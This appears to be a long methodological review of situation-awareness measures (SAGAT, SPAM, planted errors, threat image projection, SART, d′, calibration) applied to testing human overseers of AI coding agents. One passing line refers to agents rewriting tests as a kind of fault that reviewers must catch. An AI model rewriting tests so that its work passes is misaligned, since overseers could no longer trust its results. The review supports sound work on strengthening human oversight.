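A test that changes how people work may no longer measure their ordinary awareness. Endsley tested whether freezes, or just the expectation of one, affect how pilots perform. Six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions they knew there would be no freeze, in a third they expected one that never came, and in the rest they expected one and got it. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions, and the differences in how often they were shot down were not statistically significant. The pilots said they hadn't prepared for the questions. A study of six pilots can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as if a different person had flown each one, which can hide an effect when some pilots are much better than others.

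Among studies that checked for harm to performance or workload, the 2021 review found it in six of 15 SPAM studies and none of 11 SAGAT studies. If the two tests caused harm equally often, all six cases would be SPAM studies only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the SAGAT result doesn't prove that freezes are harmless, because even if SAGAT caused harm in one study in five, there would be about a 9% chance of finding none in 11 studies.

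Later evidence also suggests that real-time questions can disrupt the operator's work. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students with no air traffic control experience directed simulated traffic, and most of them took a call with three questions every two minutes. In the first session, the students who received no calls let the fewest aircraft come too close together, and those asked about the future let the most. The researchers still thought the disruption was small enough to keep using SPAM. Experts might cope better than beginners, which also limits *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques*, in which people new to the work steered aircraft icons on a simple simulator. But experience may not remove the effect, since air traffic control students in a more realistic simulation also performed worse just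 after a SPAM question than just before it.

Freezing a simulation to ask questions can disturb operators' awareness without harming their performance. Stephen Small of Harvard Medical School tried SAGAT with anaesthetists in a simulated operating theatre. He reported in Garland and Endsley's volume that the anaesthetists quickly learned to check the monitors when the investigator walked in. The moving traces disappeared at once, but some of the numbers stayed on the screen long enough to read, so the test was measuring what the anaesthetists had learned from a hurried glance. When Small let the rest of the team keep working during the questions, the anaesthetists worried about what they were missing, so he had the whole team stop.

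Reviewers disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive partly because they consider different effects. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that some look at performance and workload, while others ask whether freezing the task to ask questions changes awareness itself or disrupts real work that nobody can safely stop. Endsley suggested that an experimenter might question one pilot in flight while another flies the aircraft, but only with extreme caution. For simulations, Endsley recommends that cautious testers who also measure performance run half of the trials without freezes, so they can check for interference in their own setting.

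## Can understanding be inferred from how well someone catches faults?

A probe question can show people where to look, as when an experimenter asks a controller whether two aircraft are converging. Sarter and Woods objected that answers to such questions show what people know when asked, but not what they would have thought important on their own. They proposed building errors into realistic scenarios and watching whether operators notice them. Uhlarik and Comerford (2002) report in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* that Sarter and Woods also advised making scenarios long enough for people to settle in, and interviewing them afterwards to find out why they acted as they did.

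In the billing case, a tester could put the rounding error into an otherwise sound change and send it to the reviewer along with the day's other work. If she rejects the change and points to the rounding, she has probably understood it, and nobody has interrupted her or mentioned rounding. (Durso and colleagues also built errors into the scenarios they gave to air traffic controllers.)

### Events that demand a response

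Amy Pritchett and colleagues at MIT set out rules for designing events that test understanding in a chapter for Garland and Endsley. Each event has to be believable and call for a clear action from anyone who understands it. Standard procedures help because they often specify what a professional should do. The chapter draws on a simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman, in which airline crews met nine staged situations over three flights. In one, the crew were about to land and could overhear radio calls suggesting another aircraft was still on the runway. A crew that understood this should have abandoned the landing.

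Many crews did something weaker, such as asking the controller or each other whether they had heard correctly. In another situation, the controller failed to tell crews to turn towards the runway, although the crews could hear the aircraft ahead and behind receiving that instruction. Their actions suggested that they had noticed, but they were reluctant to assume that the controller had made a mistake. A tester who counted only decisive action would have recorded these crews as unaware. Pritchett and colleagues recommend recording weak and partial responses too, since they can reveal a lack of confidence in the information or a procedure that discourages people from acting.

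Operators can also spoil a staged event without knowing it. If a pilot flies more slowly than the experimenter expected, the other aircraft passes ahead and there is no collision to avoid. The MIT group wrote software that adjusts the other aircraft's path to the pilot's speed and position. Tests of AI agents' overseers would face the same difficulty, because an overseer who redirects the agent early may never reach the planted fault.

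A single event tests awareness of one thing, so Vidulich and colleagues tried to cover a whole mission with the Global Implicit Measure. With an expert's help, they divided an air combat mission into phases and wrote rules for each phase on matters such as speed, altitude, radar mode and choice of weapon. The simulator checks every rule many times a second and scores 1 if the pilot is following it and 0 if not. A pilot who keeps the radar in the required mode for 45 seconds of a one-minute phase scores 0.75 on that rule. Averaging across rules gives a score for the phase, and averaging across phases gives one for the mission.

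The group turned to this method after freeze probes failed to distinguish between two cockpits. Pilots answered 51% of the questions correctly in a conventional cockpit and 53% in one with experimental displays. But pilots in the conventional cockpit flew into the ground on 12.5% of trials and shot down a friendly aircraft on 12.5%, while pilots with the experimental displays did neither. The probes may have failed to detect a difference in awareness, or the new displays may have made the aircraft easier to fly without making pilots more aware.

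The Global Implicit Measure can't distinguish understanding from habit, because it defines awareness as following the rules. A pilot who sets the radar correctly out of habit gets full marks, and one who breaks a rule for a good reason loses marks. The measure suits work in which experts can specify the right action for every moment, which is rarely possible when reviewing an AI agent's code.

### Discrimination and the response criterion

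Like A′, the score used in SACRI, d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination. It combines the hit rate, H (here the share of faulty items that the overseer rejects), with the false-alarm rate, F (the share of sound items that the overseer rejects):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84, and 10% becomes about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell faulty items from sound ones at all.

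The response criterion is how much evidence of a fault an overseer needs before rejecting something. A common measure of it is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The overseer leans towards approving if c is positive and towards rejecting if it is negative.

Suppose two reviewers both catch 80% of seeded faults.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes rejected (H) | 80% | 80% |
| Sound changes rejected (F) | 10% | 50% |
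| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.1 | 0.84 − 0 ≈ 0.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | −0.42 |

Two reviewers each catch eight of the 10 faults in a batch of 500 changes. The first also rejects 49 sound changes, and the second rejects 245. If the second reviewer rejected only 10% of sound changes, as the first does, without getting better at telling faulty changes from sound ones, she would catch about a third of the faults.

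A reviewer can also discriminate well and still have a low hit rate. A third reviewer who discriminates as well as the first but rejects only 2% of sound changes will catch about 53% of the faults. She may understand the code well and need only a reason to be stricter, such as a reminder of the harm a missed fault can do. More training in how the agent fails would help the second reviewer but might do little for the third.

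The formula assumes that the evidence for a fault follows bell curves of the same shape for faulty and sound items, which is only roughly true of real work. It also gives an infinite d′ to anyone with a hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero, so testers with only a few items usually adjust the counts slightly.

In the 1980s, air force researchers used this approach to measure awareness. *Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991) describes work by Eubanks and Killeen with F-4 pilots in simulated combat. A pilot scored a hit by firing when an enemy aircraft was within the weapon's range, and a false alarm by firing when none was. Discrimination improved greatly with training. In Fracker's own experiments, it fell as the number of enemy aircraft grew, as one would expect if people had to divide their attention among more targets. But firing at the right moment also depends on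 decision-making and skill, so a low score might reflect a weakness in one of those rather than poor awareness.

Fracker also points out that false-alarm rates are hard to calculate when work is continuous. A code reviewer gives a verdict on each change, so the sound changes are easy to count. Someone who watches an agent for an hour might raise three false alarms, but the number of chances to raise one depends on how the tester divides the hour. If each quiet minute counts as one chance, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and with a hit rate of 80%, d′ is about 2.5. If each quiet second counts, the same performance gives a d′ of about 4.0. Scores from continuous monitoring are therefore comparable only when testers divided the time in the same way.

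### Fictional threats in airport X-ray screening

Many airports plant faults in security screeners' live work every day. Threat Image Projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message also appears if the screener misses the inserted image. After catching an inserted image, the screener examines the bag again without it, in case the bag contains a real threat.

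The system is meant to keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Reviewers tested in a special session where half of the items are faulty will therefore probably catch a larger share of the faults than they do in ordinary work, where nearly everything is sound.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared hit rates on these threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of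 finding the real item. If an average screener finds it 79% of the time, a screener one standard deviation above average would find it about 85% of the time.

This is better evidence than exists for most instruments that measure operators, because it links the score to the same job done with real objects. It doesn't quite show that the score predicts later results on covert tests, because the analysis used fictional threats from the six months after each covert test as well as the six months before. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

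Screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would stop 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In another study, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Hit rates at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had come to recognise the stock images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the results also became less useful for telling them apart. Airports can slow this by replacing the easiest images, and an employer who seeds faults into code would likewise need to keep writing new ones.

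The study has no false-alarm rates because the system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, many of them for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate d′, and some screeners with high hit rates may simply have reported threats more readily. Systems that insert images of whole bags, some with a threat and some without, can measure both hit rates and false-alarm rates.

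Even when both rates are known, a seeded test covers only faults that someone thought of. A screener who finds every gun in the image library may miss a weapon of a new design. A reviewer who catches rounding errors and rewritten tests may miss a kind of fault that the agent has never produced. This limitation is serious when a new model replaces the old one every few months.

### What to conclude from a catch or a miss

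People can catch faults without understanding the work. The billing reviewer might reject the faulty change because she rejects every tenth change regardless of what it does, because company routine requires a second opinion on anything that affects invoices, or because the error is so obvious that a stranger would spot it. How much a catch shows about her understanding depends on how often people who don't understand the work would catch the same fault.

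Suppose that 95% of reviewers who understand a change would catch an obvious fault in it, and 60% of those who don't would too. For a subtle fault, the figures are 40% and 5%. Before the test, there is a 50% chance that a given reviewer understands the change.

| | Chance she understands if she catches it | Chance she understands if she misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | 61% | 11% |
| Subtle fault | 89% | 39% |

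Catching an obvious fault is little evidence that an overseer understands what she supervises, but missing it is strong evidence that she doesn't. If the fault is subtle, catching it is strong evidence that she understands, and missing it is only weak evidence that she doesn't. A test that includes both kinds of fault can therefore identify people who understand well and people who understand very little.

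These figures assume that a reviewer who notices a fault will reject the change, but Midkiff and Hansman's pilots show that people may notice a problem and not act. A reviewer may approve a change she doubts because the release is due in an hour, or because her manager has overruled her last three rejections. Uhlarik and Comerford describe a controller who sees that an aircraft has vanished from the screen but deals with more urgent work first. Tiredness also affects how many faults people catch. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload detected fewer fictional threats after only ten minutes, which is too soon for them to have forgotten what a gun looks like.

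Asking for a reason with each verdict removes some of this uncertainty. A reviewer who writes "small charges now round to zero" has shown that she understands the fault, whether or not she felt able to block the change. Reviewers should give their reasons before they are told that the fault was planted, since people can easily construct a convincing explanation once they know the answer.

A missed fault matters to an employer whatever its cause, because the faulty code still goes live. But the remedy depends on the cause. Training won't help a reviewer who lacks time or authority, and extra time won't help much if she doesn't know how the agent fails.

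### Observer ratings and physiological signals

Experts can also watch people work and judge how aware they seem. Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag of Armstrong Laboratory had supervisors and fellow pilots rate the awareness of F-15 pilots, and then had 40 flight leaders fly simulated battles. Two retired fighter pilots who didn't know the earlier ratings scored the leaders' awareness, and their scores correlated with those ratings at 0.56. The chapter, also in Garland and Endsley, reports that fellow pilots' ratings of awareness correlated at 0.98 with their ratings of general ability as a fighter pilot. The raters were evidently judging overall ability and couldn't separate awareness from it. Observers also can't see what someone knows but doesn't act on.

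Physiological measures might track awareness without questions or planted faults. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 29 people and blood oxygen in the brain, using near-infrared light (fNIRS), from 24. Participants either worked on several computer tasks at once or watched automation do the work, and answered SAGAT questions. An EEG index of engagement predicted their SAGAT scores even after the researchers adjusted for workload, difficulty and performance, but the fNIRS signal didn't correlate with awareness. Critics usually object that such signals follow workload or effort. Evan Byrne of the Catholic University of America warned in 1995 that changes in heart rhythm can reflect how hard people have to work or how hard they want to. The EEG result partly answers this objection, but the researchers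 measured workload with a questionnaire, and adjusting for an imperfect measure can leave some of the effect of workload in the result. Engagement also differs from understanding, since a reviewer can concentrate hard on the rounding step and still mistake it for tidying up.

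## Do self-ratings agree with tests given to the same people?

In a 1999 study by Durso and colleagues, 12 air traffic control instructors answered SAGAT and SPAM questions, rated their own understanding, and worked through scenarios with planted errors. The sample is small, but the results are worth examining closely because few studies have used so many measures on the same people.

### Twelve controllers and four instruments

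Each instructor ran two 30-minute scenarios with planted errors. They worked alone in one and with a partner in the other, and the partner was played by the expert who had designed the errors. In some errors, a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly or didn't follow it. In another, the partner typed a wrong route into the computer. The researchers scored four errors in each scenario. The instructors, who averaged nearly 19 years in air traffic control, caught 50% of these errors alone and 54% with the partner.

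In a separate scenario without planted errors, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked the instructors to fill in a short version of SART by marking each rating on a 51-millimetre line. On average, the instructors rated their understanding at 44 and their situation awareness at 45. The two ratings correlated at 0.88, so the instructors seem to have treated them as almost the same question.

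The researchers then tested how well each instrument predicted the expert's rating of the instructors' work, the number of control actions left undone, and the planted errors the instructors caught. The table gives the share of variation in each outcome that the instrument accounted for. Some figures in the first two columns also include variation accounted for by a workload questionnaire.

| Instrument | Expert's rating | Actions left undone | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with a partner |
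|---|---|---|---|---|
| SART | 35% | 27% | None | None |
| SAGAT | 14% | 74% | None | 20% |
| SPAM | 53% | 13% | None | 33% |
| Planted errors | 69% | None | – | – |

SART appears to predict the expert's rating better than SAGAT does, but its Understanding scale contributed nothing to that result. The 35% came from the instructors' ratings of how much attention they had to spare, combined with a question about mental demand. The Understanding scale did help predict the number of actions left undone, but instructors who reported more understanding left more undone.

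One explanation is that controllers are poor judges of their own understanding. Durso and colleagues preferred another, that the instructors took "understanding" to mean understanding of the present traffic. Instructors who answered more SAGAT questions about the present correctly also left more actions undone, so they may have honestly rated the wrong kind of understanding. Similarly, the reviewer of the billing change may sincerely report that she understands it because she knows every line the agent changed, even if she hasn't worked out what it will do to the next invoices.

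None of the instruments predicted how many errors an instructor would catch when working alone. When instructors worked with a partner, those who answered more SAGAT questions about the present caught more errors, and so did those who took longer to pick up the telephone for SPAM. The researchers suggested that people absorbed in the present traffic were reluctant to turn away to answer a call. The number of planted errors an instructor caught predicted the expert's rating best, but the same expert had designed the errors and watched the instructors deal with them, so the two measures weren't independent.

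All of these results could easily change in a larger study. The researchers chose predictors by stepwise regression, with a threshold of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05. If six predictors are unrelated to one another and have no real effect, at least one will still pass a threshold of 0.15 about 62% of the time. The result for Understanding passed at 0.15 but not at 0.05, so it is only a reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere.

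### Direct comparisons of SART and probes

*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes three earlier comparisons by Endsley and others. In a 1998 study of fighter pilots, SART scores did not correlate with SAGAT scores.

In a study from 2000, air traffic controllers used a traditional display and an enhanced one. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness between the two displays, while SART and a set of real-time probes did not. Controllers who did well on SAGAT's perception questions gave themselves higher SART scores overall, but those who did well on comprehension and projection gave lower ratings for Understanding and Supply of attention. This resembles the pattern among Durso's instructors. It is more worrying than a lack of agreement because, if it holds generally, an employer who picked overseers by their self-ratings would favour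 people who notice a lot but are poor at understanding and anticipating events.

The remaining comparison, also from 2000, used a simulator for North American air defence. Teams worked through one low-workload and one high-workload scenario, and their scores on SART, SAGAT and real-time probes all differed between the two. SAGAT and real-time probe scores correlated with each other, but neither correlated with SART scores, which were related to scores on a workload questionnaire instead. The difference in SART scores is therefore weak evidence that SART measures awareness, because scores on a pure measure of workload would also have differed between the scenarios.

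Salmon and colleagues then ran their own comparison. Twenty students acted as commanders in a simulated urban battle on a university campus. Reports from the field appeared on a screen, and the students marked a map with buildings, routes, hostile areas and events such as a fire or a sniper. The researchers stopped the task at random moments for SAGAT questions and gave the students SART afterwards. They scored each map against one drawn by an expert.

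Students with higher SAGAT scores drew more accurate maps, with a correlation of 0.66. Neither SART scores nor the Understanding ratings alone correlated significantly with accuracy. The researchers also compared the overall SART score and its three parts with the overall SAGAT score and its three levels. The 16 correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.38, and none was significant.

The test of accuracy may have favoured SAGAT, because many SAGAT questions asked about things that the students also had to put on the map. But this overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the questions closest to the mapping task, about the number and location of things, didn't correlate significantly with accuracy, while questions about meaning, such as which places were most vulnerable, correlated with it at 0.69.

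The study was also too small to rule out moderate agreement between SART and SAGAT. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

The students also gave interviews after the task. The researchers compared the facts each student mentioned with an expert's list and calculated d′ from the hits and false alarms. Like SAGAT, this score had a standard of correctness, yet it correlated with neither SAGAT nor map accuracy. So two tests that both have right answers can disagree with each other, just as self-ratings can disagree with tests.

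### What the reviews add

In 2020, Endsley published a meta-analysis of studies that compared self-ratings with tests given to the same people. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that a few of the studies found moderate correlations between SART and probes, but most found no significant correlation. Results were inconsistent for the Crew Awareness Rating Scale and the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, which ask about understanding more directly. In one study of simulated train driving, ratings on a scale designed for work in which little happens correlated with SAGAT. A scale that fits the job may agree with tests better than a general one, though a single study can't establish that.

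*Measuring Situation Awareness*, published in 2026, supports the same conclusion, but all of its evidence on the validity of self-ratings comes from Endsley's meta-analysis, even though it covers 14 reviews, more than 477 studies and 38 tools. The two publications therefore count as one source on this question. Endsley has the same stake in the meta-analysis as in her review of probes, though the underlying studies come from many research groups.

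Counting how many studies found a significant correlation is also a poor way to tell whether one exists. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that when most studies in a field have less than an even chance of detecting a real effect, most will miss it, and a reader who counts the results will conclude that the effect is absent. Studies with 12 or 20 people have less than an even chance unless the correlation is large. The evidence makes close agreement between SART and SAGAT very unlikely, but a weak or moderate relationship is still possible.

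### Do probes predict performance any better?

An employer might not mind that ratings and probes disagree if the ratings predicted good work. Endsley's 2021 review of two probe methods found average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, which appeared to give probes a strong lead. Bakdash and colleagues criticised these averages because she had left out every correlation that wasn't at least marginally significant. Her reason was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is true, but if she uses significance to decide which results are relevant, the evidence can only ever support the theory.

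They went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 correlations. Endsley's figures, which also covered questions asked at the end of a trial, averaged 0.46. The average fell to 0.29 when they included every reported correlation. Even that may be too high, since 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without enough detail to include them.

The review also scored each paper on how well its test predicted performance, giving full marks if at least one correlation was significant. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29, and a typical paper tests 24 people and reports three correlations. Each correlation has a 41% chance of being significant, so the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. A fairly modest correlation would therefore produce a high score. Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley's sensitivity figures for SAGAT and SPAM rest on a similar rule, which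 is another reason to think those percentages are generous.

*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) is a larger meta-analysis that covers self-ratings as well as probes. It collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, which used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.26, a person with above-average awareness would also perform above average about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

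None of the ten measures had an average correlation with performance much above medium, which by convention means about 0.3, so probes can't be far ahead of self-ratings. SAGAT's lead would be around 0.3 if SART's true correlation with performance were zero, and around 0.1 if it were 0.2. In direct comparisons, SAGAT clearly did better among Salmon's students, but the result among Durso's instructors depended on which measure of performance the researchers chose.

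The main reason to prefer probes is therefore that a tester can check the answers, rather than how well probes predict performance.

### Confidence and workload

Endsley argues that the two disagree because self-ratings measure how confident people are in their awareness and how hard they have to work. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study that used the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, a test that asks people questions with known answers and also asks how sure they are of each answer. People with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but got fewer of them right. Confidence and accuracy were measured on the same questions, so the difference can't be due to the test covering the wrong topics.

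The link with workload is harder to interpret because the SART formula includes workload. *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)* (Braarud, 2021) examines SART together with NASA TLX, the most common workload questionnaire, for complex work like that of nuclear control room operators.

*The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* (2024) reports each part of the SART score for pilots with little flying experience, who flew a simulator first alone and then while doing a second task. Their average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0. Ratings of Demand rose by 4.4 points, which lowered the total, and ratings of Supply rose by 1.6, which raised it. By subtraction, Understanding fell by about 0.7 points, a change that just missed statistical significance. About four-fifths of the fall in the situation awareness score was therefore the net effect of pilots reporting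 that they were busier and paying more attention.

Busy people tend to lose track of things, so a scale that follows workload, as SART does, will also follow awareness on average, but not for everyone. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But 30% of participants showed no correlation between awareness and either of two measures of workload, and another 50% showed a correlation with only one of the measures. For many people, then, knowing how busy they felt would reveal little about what they knew.

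### Different questions about the same work

Another possibility is that ratings and probes both measure something real, but not the same thing. Salmon and colleagues compared the content of their instruments and found almost no overlap. SAGAT's questions covered buildings, platoons and routes, none of which appeared in SART's general items. A student could lose track of two platoons and still be right to rate the situation as stable and the information as good.

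The instruments also cover different stretches of time. A SAGAT question concerns the moment when the simulation stops, whereas a SART rating usually covers the whole task. This difference can't explain the results for Durso's instructors, because they gave their ratings during the scenario, at the points where other instructors answered questions.

Some evidence connects people's self-ratings to how they direct their attention, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than mood. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a review of eye-tracking research in which three of five studies found a relationship between eye movements and SART scores, and four of 10 found one for SAGAT and its variants. These are too few studies to rank the two instruments.

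Gerald Matthews (2019), who studies workload measurement, proposes treating ratings as a record of how operators perceive themselves, only loosely related to how they process the task. Applied to awareness, this would make self-ratings useful for questions about behaviour, such as when a reviewer will stop checking, but not as evidence of what she knows. Defending SART on the ground that it measures something different from SAGAT means accepting that it can't replace SAGAT.

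### How unreliable tests lower a correlation

Ratings and probes might also disagree because one or both are unreliable. A person's score on any test depends partly on what the test measures and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other, so it weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula for it is:

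observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It runs from 0, when all the variation is due to chance, to 1, when none of it is.

Durso and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between SAGAT scores on the present and on the future, which allows a rough estimate of SAGAT's reliability. If each set of three questions counts as half of one test, the standard correction for length puts the reliability of the whole test at (2 × 0.35) / (1 + 0.35), or about 0.52. Suppose self-ratings have a reliability of 0.80 and the true correlation between what people know and how they rate themselves is 0.60.

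observed correlation = 0.60 × √(0.52 × 0.80) ≈ 0.39

A fairly strong relationship between self-ratings and test scores would appear modest in the data. A study of 12 people would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding it statistically significant, and a study of 20 would have about a 40% chance. Researchers would need about 50 people to have an 80% chance.

These inputs are uncertain. With only 12 instructors, the correlation of 0.35 is compatible with true values from about −0.28 to 0.77. Questions about the present and the future may not belong in the same test. The reliability of 0.80 for self-ratings is an assumption, and the reviews covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* contain no evidence on the reliability of SART, the most widely used of these scales.

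Attenuation, the weakening of correlations by unreliable scores, probably explains much of the trouble with planted errors. The number of errors that Durso's instructors caught alone correlated at −0.18 with the number they caught with a partner. With four errors in each scenario, one lucky catch raises a score by 25 percentage points. If a score can't predict the same person's score on a similar test, other instruments can't be expected to predict it either. The failure of SART, SAGAT and SPAM to predict errors caught alone is therefore weak evidence against any of them. An employer who plants only a handful of faults will have the same problem.

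Attenuation from unreliable tests can shrink a positive correlation but can't make it negative, so it doesn't explain why the controllers who knew more about what the situation meant and what would happen next rated their understanding lower. Chance could produce a negative correlation in one small study, but it is a less convincing explanation when several studies find similar results.

Measurement error would also have to be extreme to hide a strong relationship completely. To reduce a true correlation of 0.60 to 0.10, both instruments would need reliabilities of about 0.17. An instrument that unreliable couldn't be expected to correlate above 0.41, the square root of its reliability, with anything. Yet SAGAT correlated at 0.66 with the accuracy of the students' maps, although a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. In the air defence study, SAGAT also agreed with real-time probes,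 which are another kind of test, while SART agreed with a workload questionnaire, which is another self-rating. Scores that were mostly luck wouldn't have produced this pattern.

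## How is overconfidence about one's own understanding measured, and how common is it?

If self-ratings largely measure confidence, as Endsley argues, testers need to know how often that confidence is justified. They can find out by asking for a confidence rating after each probe. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) link misplaced confidence to whether people rely on an AI system's suggestions or resist them.

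### Calibration bias, the calibration curve and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. The simplest measure of a mismatch is calibration bias:

calibration bias = mean confidence − proportion correct

Suppose a reviewer named Ruth answers 20 true/false questions about the billing change. Her confidence averages 85%, and 13 of her answers (65%) are correct. Her calibration bias is 0.85 − 0.65 = +0.20, which means she is overconfident. A negative figure would mean she was underconfident.

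Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for Ruth's result. Someone who gets 85% of such questions right on average would get 13 or fewer out of 20 only about 2% of the time. But 20 questions are too few to show precisely how overconfident she is. Her score is compatible with a true accuracy from 43% to 82%, and so with a bias from 0.03 to 0.42.

A calibration curve gives more detail. The tester groups the answers by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group. Ruth and her colleague Karl each gave ten answers with 100% confidence and ten with 70%, and each got 13 of the 20 right.

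| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when 100% confident | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct when 70% confident | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Calibration bias | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.215 | 0.305 |

Ruth and Karl are equally overconfident on average, but Ruth's confidence is much more useful. When she is certain, she is nearly always right, so she can spend her remaining time rechecking the points she doubts. Karl is no more accurate when he is certain than when he isn't, so he can't use his doubts to decide what to recheck.

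The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, does reflect this difference. ForecastWatch's *Brier Score (BS)* gives the formula:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(f − o)²

Here f is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who says "50%" to every question scores 0.25, so Karl would have scored better by reporting that he was guessing.

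The Brier score is a penalty for poor calibration, minus resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels), plus a term that depends only on the share of answers that are right. Ruth's score is 0.050 − 0.0625 + 0.2275, and Karl's is 0.080 − 0.0025 + 0.2275. Because of the last term, Brier scores from easy and hard tests aren't comparable. Testers should report the parts separately, since an overconfident person with good resolution can score the same as a well-calibrated person with none.

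### Being more confident when right than when wrong

Some testers ask people only to estimate their total score at the end. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of people who think they got 75% of the items right and did get 75% right. They are perfectly calibrated by this measure, but they may not know which answers were right. To find out whether they do, testers need a confidence rating for each answer.

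Researchers can analyze those ratings with signal detection theory. Psychologists call judging the situation a type 1 task and judging one's own answer a type 2 task. The type 2 hit rate is the share of a person's correct answers given with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. If only a rating of 100% counts as high confidence, Ruth has a type 2 hit rate of 69% (9 of 13) and a false-alarm rate of 14% (1 of 7). Karl's rates are 46% and 57%.

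These rates depend partly on how much people know, because evidence strong enough to give the right answer also makes it easier to recognise a doubtful one. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, work out the rates expected of a person with a d′ of 2 who doesn't favour either answer. If this person reports high confidence only when the evidence is at least one standard deviation from the dividing line, the type 2 hit rate will be 59% and the false-alarm rate 14%. With a d′ of 1 and the same false-alarm rate, the hit rate would be only about 35%.

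Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person made full use of the evidence behind each answer. If a reviewer's d′ and meta-d′ are both 2, her confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones as well as her evidence allows. If her meta-d′ is 1 instead, her confidence distinguishes them only as well as expected for someone with half her d′. Researchers often divide meta-d′ by d′ to compare people who know different amounts.

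Software can calculate meta-d′ from a table of answers and confidence ratings, but it needs many trials. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, each person completed 480 or 780 trials so that the researchers could draw reliable calibration curves. Ruth gave seven wrong answers, so changing her confidence in one of them would move her type 2 false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points. An employer can roughly estimate calibration bias from 20 probes, but should combine type 2 results from many tests before using them to judge anyone.

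### True/false probes with confidence ratings

*Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a method for military exercises that combines probes with confidence ratings. People read statements, such as one about enemy tanks leaving a city, mark each as true or false, and rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high". Half of the statements are false. The tester can then compare accuracy with confidence, and can also calculate d′ (how well a person tells true statements from false ones) and the response criterion (how far they lean toward answering "true" or "false").

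False statements are hard to write because their wording can reveal that they are false. McGuinness's team showed its statements to people who knew nothing about the scenario and asked how likely each was to be true. When these people could guess the answer, the team rewrote the statement. An intelligence specialist also checked that each statement mattered to the mission.

In February 2003, the team tried the method in a two-week exercise led by the US Joint Forces Command. Fifty-eight players in five countries worked online to understand a fictional crisis, and every two hours they judged five statements. Forty-five players judged at least 100 statements.

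One national team, which McGuinness calls team A, accepted 81% of the true statements, compared with an average of 68% for the other four. But team A also accepted 45% of the false statements, the highest rate of any team. All five teams had an average d′ between 1.1 and 1.3, so team A was no better at telling true statements from false ones. It was more willing to answer "true", and a test with only true statements would have wrongly ranked it first.

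### Turning words into percentages

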